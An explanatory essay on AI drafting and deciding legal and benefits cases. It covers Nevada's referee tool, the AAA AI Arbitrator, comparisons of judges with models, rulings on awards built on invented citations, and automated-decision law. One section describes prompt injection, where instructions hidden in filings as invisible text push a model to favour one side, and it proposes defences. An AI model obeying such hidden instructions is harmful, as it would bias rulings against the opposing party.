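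State senator Dina Neal also objected that claimants do not consent to the AI and may not know about it, and she distrusts Google's growing hold on public data. The agency has a fairly strong answer on data, which stay in the continental United States under encryption keys the state controls. Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, reviewed the contract and security documents and thought the platform was secure. He was more worried that reviewers would trust the AI too much, and that it might be biased or invent information. Senator Skip Daly also expected staff to come to trust it too much: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." Neal plans to propose an AI oversight bill in 2027, after an earlier one failed.

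Nevada's referee heard the witnesses, which gives her one advantage over the AAA's arbitrator. If the draft states that the worker told her manager she was leaving, but the referee remembers the manager telling the worker not to come back, she can correct it. But a referee with a full schedule may not remember, and a draft with the error will read as smoothly as one without it.

Her signature also makes the mistake much harder to undo, because it turns a sentence in a draft into a finding of fact. The worker can appeal to the state's Board of Review and then to court, but a Nevada court generally accepts the agency's factual findings if there is evidence to support them. The employer's testimony would probably be enough here. If the software had misread the law, a judge could correct the error much more freely. So referees should probably spend most of their checking time on the facts, comparing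 each finding with the recording or the documents.

### The war-crimes experiment

The AAA and Nevada have released little evidence about how well their software decides cases. Two experiments at the University of Chicago tested more general models on cases that federal judges had already decided. The earlier one, *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025), repeated an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 federal judges. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), each judge decided a simulated war-crimes appeal that the researchers had adapted from a real case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia.

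The experiment varied whether the materials portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent, the earlier rulings that guide later cases. Combining these gives four versions of the case. If sympathetic defendants do better than unsympathetic ones in otherwise identical appeals, the portrayal must be influencing the result. The same reasoning applies to precedent.

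Sympathy influenced the judges. OpenAI's GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, responding strongly to precedent and not to sympathy. Law students in the same experiment had behaved much like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran then reworded their instructions to try to make the model act more like the judges, but this didn't work. They called the model a formalist, a decision-maker who applies legal rules strictly and ignores anything outside them.

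The experiment divided 31 judges among four versions, so only about eight saw each one, which is too few to measure the effect of sympathy precisely. It provides better evidence about GPT-4o, because researchers can run a model on the same materials as often as they like.

### The choice-of-law experiment

In a second study, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges on a dispute over a car accident. A driver had offered a friend a ride and crashed, injuring the friend. The accident was connected to more than one state, so the judge had to choose which state's law applied. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, the researchers varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the judge had to apply a rule or a standard. A rule gives a definite test, such as applying the law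 of the place where the accident happened, while a standard requires more judgment, such as deciding which state has the most significant relationship to the dispute and applying its law.

GPT-5 chose the legally correct answer every time, while the judges did so 52 percent of the time. Guessing between the two possible answers would produce about the same rate, but the judges were not necessarily guessing. Because moving the accident to another state can change the correct answer, a judge who preferred the same state's law wherever the accident happened would also be right in about half the versions.

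The judges followed the law more often under the rule than under the standard, as lawyers would expect, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also made errors under the rule, where the answer should have been clearest.

### Errors or useful discretion

In a passage quoted by Cynthia Norton, a US bankruptcy judge in Kansas City, Posner and Saran argue that human judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because they can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad outcome. They also argue that GPT-4o decided much as the students did, so unless students make better judges than professionals, GPT-4o must be the worse judge. Posner made the same point in a 2026 lecture by asking the audience whether they would want law students to be judges, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

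The comparison with students is weak evidence. Experienced judges surely do many things better than students, but this difference may not be one of them. Experience could teach judges when a rule gives a bad result, or it could make them more willing to trust their reactions to a defendant. Two people who helped commit the same crime should not get different answers on the same legal question because one of them seems nicer.

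The argument from discretion is even weaker in the car accident case. Mercy might justify bending a criminal rule, but it is harder to see what moral purpose a judge serves by applying the wrong state's law to a crash. Some departures under the standard may be defensible, because "most significant relationship" leaves room for disagreement and the researchers had to choose one answer as correct. That defense doesn't cover the errors under the rule. The two studies are therefore reasonable evidence that language models can apply a settled rule to agreed facts more reliably than busy judges do, but they don't establish how often a judge should be allowed to depart from the rule.

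Most disputes about benefits differ from these two experiments, which supplied the relevant materials in an orderly packet and did not ask anyone to decide who was telling the truth. The warehouse worker's appeal depends on what her manager said, and the record may consist of conflicting testimony and blurry photographs of a work schedule. This difference may partly explain why GPT-5 was right every time in an experiment while Nevada's tool struggled to find the right statute. Google's tool is also a different system from GPT-5, so the comparison is rough.

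Posner doubts that AI will replace judges soon, partly because a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. Judges' published opinions also do not always reveal why they ruled as they did, a problem he calls the paradox of the official story. A model trained on those opinions learns to write the official story, so a fluent draft is poor evidence that the reasoning behind it was sound.

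### Consistency across runs and models

A language model chooses each word from a set of probabilities, so it can give different answers to the same question. In 2025 Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme tested three leading models of the time on 500 legal questions drawn from real disputes between two parties. They asked each question many times in identical words, with the randomness setting at its minimum, and all three models still sometimes gave different answers about who should win. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since replaced those models, and newer ones may be more consistent, as GPT-5 was on the car accident.

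Inconsistency matters most in close cases. Suppose a model favors one party in 70 percent of runs on the same file. Two runs would then disagree 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), but an arbitrator who sees only one draft can't know this, because the draft will sound confident whichever side it favors. Posner said of such cases, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." One practical improvement would be to run the model several times and, whenever the outcomes differ, show the arbitrator the best draft for each side.

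Different models can also predictably favor different sides. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* argues that this leads parties to fight over which model arbitrates, instead of which person. A company that knows a certain version tends to rule for businesses has an incentive to name it in its contracts, but an update could change how the model rules a few months later.

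The AAA's rules specify which version of the rules governs a case, but not which version of the model is used. Didia says that organizations must retest their systems whenever the underlying model changes, and that many don't know which model their tools run on. She also says the AAA continuously scores its system's performance and watches for decline. If the AAA published those scores with the date of each model change, a losing party could check whether an update came just before its case.

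### Wording and bias

Models can also change their answers when someone rewords the question. This matters beyond the two systems described here, since surveys suggest that most federal judges now use AI in some way. One appellate judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He disclosed that he had asked and found the answer helpful, though the point didn't decide the case. Some scholars want courts to use models this way regularly, and a few would let models decide whole cases.

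Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* that models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. They found the results that supporters rely on brittle and often arbitrary. They also argue that even if a model always gave the same answer, someone would still have to show that the answer measures what a court needs to know, such as what the people who signed the policy understood "landscaping" to mean. This second objection is the more lasting one, because better models may well give steadier answers, which would address only the first.

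A tool like Nevada's works from what claimants said at a hearing, so the way they speak could affect its output. In a 2024 study in *Nature*, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues asked several language models to sentence hypothetical murder defendants based only on a short statement by each defendant. The models chose the death penalty in about 28 percent of cases when the statement was in African American English and about 23 percent when it was in standard American English. No court would sentence anyone on such evidence, and the models are old, so these numbers do not predict errors in unemployment appeals, but they do show that a model can respond to how people speak even when nobody mentions their race. Nevada could test for this cheaply by rewriting the testimony in old appeals in different dialects, keeping the facts the same, and checking whether the outcomes change.

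### Instructions hidden in filings

Both systems also read documents that the parties supply, and each party wants to win. A party could hide an instruction in a filing, such as white text on a white page that tells the model to treat that party's evidence as more credible. A human reader would see nothing unusual, but software that extracts the text would pass the instruction to the model. Computer scientists call this prompt injection. In 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* found 17 research papers with hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to praise them.

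AI developers can train models to ignore such instructions and can scan documents for invisible text, but neither defense is perfect. Human review helps only if the instruction noticeably changes the draft. An arbitrator would find it odd if a draft suddenly praised the developer's honesty, but not if it gave the developer's invoices slightly more weight. The AAA's feedback stage might expose a crude attempt, because both parties see the summaries, but a careful one could leave the summaries accurate and affect only the analysis, which the parties never see. A better safeguard would be to give each side the other's filings as plain text, exactly as the model receives them. Hidden instructions would be easy to find in that form, and the opposing party has the strongest motive to look for them.

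## When the law accepts a machine's decision

A Nevada referee's signature makes a ruling binding even if software drafted it. Courts seldom ask who did the reasoning in a signed ruling. In 2026, though, courts in Canada, South Africa and India each had to deal with a ruling that relied on nonexistent cases, and they disagreed about what the consequences should be.

### Who is supposed to decide

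Statutes, constitutions and contracts usually name the person who decides. A benefits statute names the head of a department, and an arbitration clause lets the parties choose an arbitrator. That person must use the power personally unless the law that grants it allows delegation. Large departments could not function if courts applied this rule literally, so English courts have accepted since 1943 that officials can decide in a minister's name.

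Courts also allow decision-makers to get help. A judge can use a clerk's research or discuss a case with colleagues, as long as the judge stays responsible for the reasons.

People who rely on a computer-generated decision can lose out if nobody with the power to decide actually made it. In 2014 the Australian tax office wrote to a man named Pintarich, stating that a payment of about A$839,000 would settle his debt, including interest. He paid, but the tax office later demanded more interest. An official had produced the letter from a computer template without reading it. In 2018 a majority of the Full Federal Court sided with the tax office. It held that a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion in their own mind, and that the official had never concluded that the extra interest should be dropped. Justice Duncan Kerr dissented, objecting that agencies should not be able to disown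 what they tell people on this basis.

### The Quebec award with invented authorities

In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), a Quebec Superior Court case, the operator of a Montreal care home, Osman, wanted about C$1.2 million from a public health authority for a period when it had beds available but no residents. The authority refused in November 2021. The parties' agreement allowed 90 days for a written notice of disagreement, but Osman's association, ARIHQ, did not send one until August 2024. An arbitrator chosen from a list of ten heard the parties for half a day in July 2025. A month later, he dismissed the claim because the notice was late.

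Osman and ARIHQ asked the court to annul the award. They first argued that a contract cannot shorten the three years the law allows for such claims. The court rejected this argument, partly because an arbitrator's legal error is not a ground for annulment and partly because Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a similar notice requirement. The arbitrator's conclusion could therefore have stood.

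The second argument was about how he had reached it. He supported his own reasoning with five authorities:

- an article by a legal scholar, which nobody could find;
- three court decisions whose reference numbers led to unrelated cases;
- an arbitration award that Quebec's legal publisher confirmed did not exist.

The award's other citations appeared only where it summarized the parties' arguments.

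The health authority objected that no expert had shown that the arbitrator used AI. Justice Martin Sheehan answered that a civil court needs only to find that something is more likely than not. Because every legal source behind the reasoning was invented, he concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and given up his role of checking the result.

This inference goes further than the evidence. The citations show that the arbitrator did not check his sources, but he could have decided the case at the hearing and then asked a chatbot for cases to support his decision. The court's better argument is that writing reasons is part of deciding. It quoted the Court of Appeal's observation that people who judge often realize a first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it in writing. An arbitrator who has software write the justification loses that check, even if he chose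 the outcome himself.

The court also justified the rule against delegation on the grounds that the parties had chosen this arbitrator for his own judgment and that he had a duty to keep his deliberations secret from outsiders. It cited the Canadian Judicial Council's guidance that no judge may delegate decisions to an assistant or a computer program. Some of its remarks about AI are less convincing. It described computer programs as following fixed logic to a predetermined result, which fits a decision tree much better than a language model.

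The health authority cited Federal Court rulings that upheld visa refusals by officers using Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that displays applicants' information. Justice Sheehan distinguished those rulings because the evidence in those cases showed that an officer, not the software, had made the decision.

To annul an award on this ground, a court must find a significant breach of the agreed procedure and weigh how far it damaged the integrity of the process and affected the award. Justice Sheehan wrote that an award with some wrong references, or with AI used only for drafting, might survive if the use was minor or concerned a less important issue. He left open whether a court hearing an appeal or a judicial review could uphold a decision that contained no error or was reasonable, despite the faulty procedure. Sookman (2026) reads the case as applying when a model effectively decides the dispute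 and writes the reasons, but not when it is only a tool.

The court gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator. Osman may well lose again, since its notice was late, but this time the decision will come from someone who has considered the question.

Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* says this is apparently the first time a state court has set aside an AI-drafted award. It also notes that the Quebec provision closely matches one in the New York Convention, the treaty under which courts in most countries enforce foreign awards. Courts elsewhere could follow the reasoning, though most also require a serious defect or a link between the defect and the result.

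The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator is in a stronger position because the parties agree beforehand that software will draft the award. But the agreed procedure also includes review by a human arbitrator, so a party who could prove that the arbitrator signed the award without reading it would have an argument much like Osman's.

### The South African school case

In *FJL v TGO* (2026), a case in the High Court of South Africa, a divorced father had agreed to pay for his two children's private schooling. He stopped paying in March 2025, and in November he asked the court to move them to a public school. An acting judge ordered that they stay at their private school. The father tried to appeal, which would have suspended the order, so the acting judge issued a second judgment keeping it in force in the meantime.

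The second judgment contained about a dozen errors. Some citations led to the wrong case, and some quotations joined passages from different judgments. The acting judge relied in several paragraphs on a case that did not exist, *Lubbe v Volkswagon SA*. Lawyers for both parents agreed on the errors, and a librarian confirmed them. The mother's lawyer had not supplied any of the faulty references.

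Two of the three appeal judges upheld the order because they thought it was correct, and declined to discuss AI. Lawyers for both sides had accepted that the errors did not make the order void.

Justice Opperman agreed with the outcome but wrote separately. She considered AI the most plausible explanation for the invented case, but did not find that the acting judge had used it, because he had not had a chance to respond. If she could have concluded that a machine had really made the decision, she would have held that this violated the father's constitutional right to have a court decide his dispute. Instead, she reconsidered the facts under real law, reached the same result, and referred the acting judge to the legal profession's regulator.

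The law firm Webber Wentzel argues in *The right to a human judge* that such a right may be nearly impossible to enforce. Judges deliberate in confidence, and South African law gives parties no way to see how a judge drafted a ruling. The errors came to light only because the father's lawyers checked the citations.

*ARIHQ* has the same weakness. If the citations in a draft are real, nothing in it will show that the judge signed it without reading it, and newer models are less likely to invent citations. So while fake cases are good evidence of carelessness, finding none does little to show that a person made the decision.

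### India's stricter rule

The Supreme Court of India went further than either court in *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd. & Anr* (2026). A bank wanted to start insolvency proceedings against a company that had guaranteed a loan. A tribunal in Mumbai allowed this in 2024, citing six judgments. Three of the citations did not exist, and the other three attributed invented paragraphs to real cases. The bank swore that its lawyers had not supplied them. An appeal tribunal then listed the same six judgments in its own ruling without noticing anything wrong.

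The Supreme Court set aside both rulings and sent the case back, without saying whether the bank should win. It declared that a ruling relying on material invented by AI is "no decision in the eyes of the law", even if there is only "an iota" of it and whether or not it affected the result.

Indian courts had sometimes been more lenient. The Lokmat Times reports that when the Andhra Pradesh High Court found that a trial court had relied on AI-generated precedents, it issued a warning but decided the case on its merits and dismissed the challenge. The Supreme Court then took up the issue.

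India's rule is simple and gives judges a strong reason to check their sources, but it can harm innocent people. Suppose the warehouse worker wins her unemployment appeal on clear evidence, and the ruling includes one invented case on a minor point. Under the Indian rule, her employer could have the ruling set aside, and she would have to wait for another one. Quebec's approach would probably protect her, because the court would consider whether the fake citation mattered.

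The courts disagreed partly because they had different powers. Justice Opperman could decide the school dispute again and so spare the children another delay. A Quebec court cannot redo an arbitrator's decision, so it had to either uphold or annul the award. Deciding the case again on real law is usually the better remedy when a higher court has the power to do so.

### Statutes that authorize computer decisions

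A legislature can avoid the delegation problem by authorizing the machine in advance. Since 2001, Australia's social security law has allowed the head of the department to arrange for computer programs under their control to make any decision the department head could make. The law then treats the program's decision as the department head's own. In Britain, the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make a decision if an officer is responsible for the computer's operation.

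These provisions prevent the problem Pintarich faced. The agency cannot disown a refusal by saying that nobody thought about it, and the claimant can appeal as if an official had made it.

But attributing a decision to an official only settles who made it, not whether it was lawful. Robodebt operated under a statute that already authorized computer decisions, yet its debts were unlawful because averaged income did not prove that people owed them. Attribution can also be a fiction, since a department head who is legally responsible for a million automated letters has probably read none of them.

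Germany's general rule allows a fully automated administrative decision only if a specific law permits it and the official would have had no discretion or room for judgment, a limit that Australia's provision does not have. Under the German rule, software could calculate a fixed fee, but it could not decide whether an employer's conduct gave a worker good cause to quit.

Australia's government began consulting in late 2024 on the legal framework that the Robodebt royal commission had recommended. Under a narrower reform that takes effect on December 10, 2026, organizations covered by the Privacy Act, including federal agencies, must state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their computer programs make, or substantially help to make, using personal information. This helps researchers and lawyers more than claimants, who are unlikely to read a privacy policy before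 disputing a debt.

### Europe's rule on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorizes it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to give their side, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

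The word "solely" appears to leave a large loophole, because an organization could have an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that loophole in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the lender made the decision.

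The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had nobody to question, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA could have replied that it had decided nothing. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with poor scores.

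The ruling matters for benefit agencies that buy or build risk scores. If officials refuse nearly everyone the model scores badly, the score may legally be the decision, even though an official signs each letter. The law is less clear when officials depart from the score fairly often, as the bail commissioners in Dane County did. A European agency with a similar record could argue that its staff did not draw strongly on the score, while a claimant could reply that the score still determined the outcome for people near the cutoff. The test also depends on what staff do across many cases, which a single claimant will struggle to find out.

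### Britain's looser rule

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since reversed its default rule on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on these decisions came into force in February 2026, organizations can generally make significant decisions by machine alone if they tell the people affected, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request.

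Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. An agency can use such data for a fully automated decision only if the person explicitly consents, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorized by law. The distinction makes sense for privacy but less sense for benefits decisions. A claim about why someone left a warehouse job may involve no health data, yet a wrong refusal could leave the worker unable to pay her rent.

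The act counts a decision as solely automated if it had no meaningful human involvement. Anyone assessing this must consider how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers can define meaningful involvement in particular situations by regulation. Involvement that meets the legal test may still not catch mistakes in practice.

### Canada's impact levels

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in force since 2019, ties safeguards to the harm a decision could do. It applies to federal departments, so it did not cover the Quebec arbitrator. It includes systems that only support an official's decision as well as those that replace one. Before using a system, the department answers a questionnaire and publishes the result, which places the system at one of four levels:

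| Level | Likely effect of the decision | Can software decide alone? |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; brief and reversible | Yes |
| II | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | Yes |
| III | High; lasting and hard to reverse | No, a person must make the final decision |
| IV | Very high; irreversible | No, a person must make the final decision |

Higher levels also bring stricter requirements, such as more demanding outside review. This is sensible, because a parking permit doesn't need as much scrutiny as a deportation. The weakness is that departments rate their own systems. An official might consider a stopped benefit reversible because the department can pay the arrears later, but the recipient may have been evicted by then. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Goldberg v. Kelly*.

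### The EU's AI Act and its later dates

The GDPR regulates decisions that use personal data, while the AI Act regulates AI systems. The Act classifies AI as high-risk if it is meant to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case (European Union, 2024). It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, which includes arbitration. Nevada's drafting tool would almost certainly count as high-risk if a European court used it.

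The European Union also lists AI that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or revoke those benefits. Its *Recital 58* explains that people who apply for such benefits typically depend on them and are vulnerable in relation to the authority.

The law allows high-risk systems, but their makers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical records and design for human oversight. The agencies and courts that use these systems have duties of their own. Affected people have a right to an explanation of some decisions.

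Draft guidance that the European Commission circulated in May 2026 excludes tools that only transcribe court hearings from the high-risk list, even though errors in the transcript could affect someone's rights. If a tool transcribed a manager's "don't come back" as "do come back", the mistake could decide the warehouse worker's case. The draft also excludes software that only indicates which official should assess a claim. That seems reasonable when the software divides work among officials with the same role, but not when it puts some claimants in a slow fraud queue.

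These duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed them for courts, benefits and the other listed uses until December 2, 2027. Systems already in use by then have more time:

- Public authorities and their suppliers have until August 2, 2030.
- Other organizations have to comply only if they significantly change the system's design after December 2, 2027.

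A benefits agency that installs a scoring tool in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before the duties apply. A private arbitration service that did the same might never have to comply if it didn't change the tool's design. Article 22 of the GDPR still applies in the meantime.

### Bans, safeguards and consent

If the warehouse worker lived outside the United States, her country's rules would determine whether a computer alone could refuse her claim:

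| Where she claims | Can a computer alone refuse her? |
|---|---|
| Australia | Yes, and the refusal counts as the department head's own |
| United Kingdom | Yes, but she can demand human intervention and contest it |
| An EU country | In practice, only if a law authorizes it and protects her interests |
| Canada, for a federal benefit | Only if the department rates the system at Level I or II |

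Some countries prohibit particular uses outright. French law bars courts from basing a ruling about someone's behavior on automated processing that evaluates their personality. It also bars online arbitration services from relying on an algorithm alone. Such bans suit decisions where a person's judgment is essential, such as assessing remorse. They are harder to justify for a benefit that depends on a date of birth and a payroll record, because having a person decide adds delay and perhaps typing errors.

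Consent suits disputes between parties who can refuse without serious hardship, such as construction firms offered the AI Arbitrator. Someone who needs unemployment benefit to pay rent has no comparable choice, and according to the GDPR, consent to a public authority is unlikely to be freely given.

That leaves safeguards for most public decisions, and nearly all the regimes rely on a person being involved at some point. Yet a court can rarely tell whether that person did anything. It would help if drafting tools recorded how long the decision-maker had the draft open, which documents they read and what they changed. Stronger penalties for invented citations would help less and won't solve this, since people would mainly learn to check the citations. Judges would object that the records expose confidential deliberations, but a court could give them to a judicial conduct body and keep them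 from the parties.

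## Arguments for and against machine judges

Many laws that keep a person involved in decisions reflect a fear that software will get cases wrong. That fear may fade as software improves. In Posner and Saran's car accident experiment, a language model already applied the law more reliably than federal judges did. If a program could find facts and apply the law at least as accurately as human judges, some objections to machine judges would disappear, but others would remain because they don't depend on accuracy.

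### Judging by results

Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, argues that we should accept a program as a judge if its rulings are as sound as the average judge's, even if nothing inside it resembles human judgment. In his view, a judge's job is to produce sound rulings, so such a program does the job equally well. It doesn't have to match the best judges, because they don't hear most people's cases.

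Volokh proposes a contest in which a program and, say, ten ordinary judges do the same ten tasks. A panel of experts reads their opinions without knowing who wrote which. On questions of law, the program passes if its opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the average judge's do. He proposes a separate test for fact-finding, using cases where the organizers know which witnesses are lying. A program that kept passing could move from drafting opinions to deciding cases, much as a law firm stops checking an associate's briefs once it makes her a partner. Volokh accepts that most American courts couldn't let a program decide cases without constitutional amendments.

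The test's weak point is that it relies on persuasion. An opinion in the warehouse worker's appeal that leaves out the manager's text message could persuade everyone who hasn't read the file. The panel could read the files too, but then the test takes about as much work as deciding the cases again. An average can also hide errors that fall mostly on one kind of claimant. Volokh has a good answer to this second problem, which is that testers can rerun a case with only a witness's race or sex changed. Nobody can reliably do this with a human judge.

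### Equal treatment and human inconsistency

People in the same legal position should get the same result. Human judges often give them different ones, and a program could be more consistent.

There is strong evidence that judges decide similar cases differently. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales and two colleagues found that Colombian asylum seekers in Miami's immigration court had a 5 percent chance of winning before one judge and 88 percent before another.

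Supporters of machine judges often prefer to cite a more entertaining study, from 2011, of Israeli parole hearings. It found that the share of favorable rulings fell from about 65 percent to nearly zero over a session and recovered after a meal break. Inforrm's *I would rather be judged by a robot* (2026), a playful debate speech credited to the AI model Claude "as told to" the barrister Zoe McCallum, cites the study to point out that software doesn't get hungry. Other researchers dispute the finding, as the speech's notes acknowledge. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard found that the order of cases was not random, because prisoners without lawyers, who win less often, tended to come last before a break. Andreas Glöckner showed with simulations that part of the drop would appear if judges avoided starting long cases shortly before a break, since favorable rulings take longer. Hunger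 may still matter a little, but the asylum figures are a much better baseline.

Consistency has little value by itself. Robodebt averaged people's incomes very consistently, and it was wrong. If a program is already accurate, consistency adds most where the law allows several correct answers, such as any sentence from two to five years, because two accurate judges can still treat the same defendant very differently.

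### Access for people who now wait

Inforrm's speech also cites the backlog in the Crown Court, which hears serious criminal cases in England and Wales. The backlog reached 80,000 cases at the end of 2025, and some defendants and complainants were waiting three to five years for a trial. For someone who would otherwise wait years or give up, a fast machine ruling may be much better than a human one that comes too late.

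This argument works only if a shortage of judges' time causes the delay. A criminal trial also needs lawyers, witnesses and usually a jury, so a machine that gave instant verdicts would leave much of the queue in place. The argument is more convincing for a tribunal like British Columbia's, where cases that are ready still wait months for a member to decide them.

Faster rulings could also create two classes of justice. Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" to describe how elites keep human attention while everyone else gets machine approximations. Someone who now gets no hearing would still gain from a machine hearing. But if wealthy people could pay for human judges, the people with the most political influence would have little reason to care whether the machine worked.

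### Reasons and someone to answer for them

A losing party is entitled to ask why she lost. Opponents of machine judges add that somebody must be able to defend the answer, and that a program can't. The Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira makes a strong version of this argument in an article summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026). He argues that a court's power to bind people depends on case-specific reasons that a human judge wrote and can defend. He thinks a statistical system's outputs are correlations, which can't serve as such reasons however accurate the system is.

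*The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (Tasioulas, 2024) opens with a dialogue by Plato in which the speakers agree that a doctor who persuades his patients while curing them is better than one who only cures them. But this is an argument for explaining decisions, whoever makes them, and a language model can answer a claimant's questions for longer than any busy judge would.

Volokh replies, much as Posner observed, that human judges' written reasons don't always reveal why they ruled as they did. Daily Journal's *Algorithms and the persuadable judge* concedes that human judges are black boxes of a sort, but points out that the law gives them factors to consider and that appeal courts correct them. With an algorithm's decision, the article argues, it is unclear what an appeal court would review. This problem is serious for a bare risk score but less so for a language model, because an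 appeal court can read the model's opinion and reject its reasoning.

But a program can't take responsibility for its opinion. When a South African judgment cited a case that did not exist, Justice Opperman could refer the acting judge to his profession's regulator. No one can discipline a program, so a person or an office has to answer for what it does. A minister answers for thousands of decisions made by officials, and the person responsible for a program likewise need not decide every case. The argument from reasons therefore supports only a requirement that a named official explain and correct the program's rulings.

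Making a person responsible for a decision also means little if that person has a reason not to overrule the software. *Reason-giving without reasoners* (AUSPUBLAW, 2025) quotes a description of Nevada's plan, under which the agency investigates the discrepancy whenever a referee disagrees with the software's recommendation. This should help the agency find faults in the software, but busy referees may also learn that accepting its recommendation causes them less trouble.

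### Mercy and exceptions

Rules written in advance sometimes produce results that nobody would defend. Suppose the warehouse worker files her appeal a day late because her child was in the hospital, and the law has no exception for that. Opponents argue that justice requires someone who can excuse her, and that a program has only the discretion its designers gave it. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, partly agrees, because the designers of the programs he considers must specify the programs' goals completely, while human judges can leave the law open and let it develop.

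Language models have weakened that premise, since they can read the worker's letter about her child without a rule about hospitals. Volokh would also have his panel grade opinions for compassion. He thinks we need compassionate judgments, whether or not the judge is capable of compassion.

A harder problem is scale, because a program that excuses every late appeal with similar facts has effectively changed the deadline for the whole state, while a referee who excuses one has only made an exception. The program's approach may well be fairer, since every parent with a child in the hospital gets the same leniency. But it is a new rule, and the legislature or a court should adopt it openly.

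### Judgment by a fellow citizen

Another argument against machine judges is that only someone who could stand in the defendant's place has the right to judge him. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson call this role-reversible judgment and argue that in a democracy, the people who judge should themselves be open to judgment. A program can never be arrested or lose benefits, however accurate it is.

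In *Chief Justice John Roberts is a Robot*, Kerr and Mathen (2014) test a similar intuition by imagining that the head of the US Supreme Court turns out to be a machine and asking whether it matters that an AI made many landmark decisions. In a passage Volokh quotes, they argue that following a rule means sharing the way of life around it, which is hard to imagine for something that never had a childhood. Volokh replies that if the machine's opinions fit the rules, it has followed the rules. This answers the argument about rules, but not the one about equals judging one another.

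The argument has limited reach, though, because few people now get a judge much like themselves. Volokh reports that juries decide less than 0.6 percent of civil filings and 3 percent of criminal filings in the states that report figures. In England and Wales, 70 percent of court judges are former barristers and 1.6 percent of judges are Black, according to Inforrm's speech. The argument is weak for a parking fine and most convincing for serious crimes, where a verdict condemns a person in the community's name. Volokh himself is open to letting criminal defendants insist on human jurors.

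van Grunsven (2026), in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law’s Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, is concerned with a loss to society as a whole. Legal cases can teach people to notice wrongs they had overlooked. For example, US courts began to treat sexual harassment at work as discrimination in the 1970s, after women brought cases that judges had at first dismissed. A program trained on the earlier rulings might have kept dismissing them, and by the standards of existing law it would have scored as accurate.

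### Codified and equitable justice

In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, Re and Solow-Niederman (2019) distinguish equitable justice, in which a judge makes a discretionary moral judgment, from codified justice, which favors standard rules over discretion. They predict that AI will make codified justice cheaper and apparently more impartial, so people will come to value it more. They also expect lawmakers to change the law to suit AI as a result. In some places, for instance, a killing counts as murder only if the killer had a "malignant heart". Once software handles the rest of the case well, that moral question could seem inefficient, and a legislature might replace it with something easier to measure.

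This is a prediction about what societies will do, so accurate software doesn't refute it and might speed up the change. But the trend also has causes other than AI. The federal sentencing guidelines and the grids that agencies use for disability benefits didn't need AI, and Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, notes that both are among the article's own examples of codified justice.

The premise that individual attention is expensive is also weaker than it was in 2019. A language model can read a claimant's ten-page letter for almost nothing, which could make equitable justice cheaper. But if models keep applying rules as strictly as they did in Posner and Saran's experiments, they may read the details of each case and still rarely make exceptions because of them.

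One response is to divide the work between machines and human judges. Jotwell compares this to soccer, where video generally settles whether a goal was scored, but the referee decides on penalties and ejections, using video only as guidance. Germany similarly limits the full automation of discretionary decisions. Re and Solow-Niederman warn that pressure for efficiency could erode such a division. They put more hope in governments shaping the market, for example by building a public judging tool or buying only from nonprofits.

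### Huq's alternative

Huq concludes that none of these concerns justifies a general right to a human decision. He focuses on high-volume decisions with plenty of past data, such as welfare and bail, where he thinks software will often make fewer errors. He cites a study of domestic violence cases that estimated using software could cut reoffending among released defendants from 20 to 10 percent. That figure alone doesn't prove better judgment, since a program can lower the rate by releasing fewer people.

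He also doubts that people have an interest in taking part for its own sake. Most criminal defendants take part through lawyers, so he thinks the law mainly protects their choice of representative. This seems too quick, because a lawyer still tells the client's story to someone who can change the outcome, and *Goldberg v. Kelly* required that welfare recipients have a chance to do that in person.

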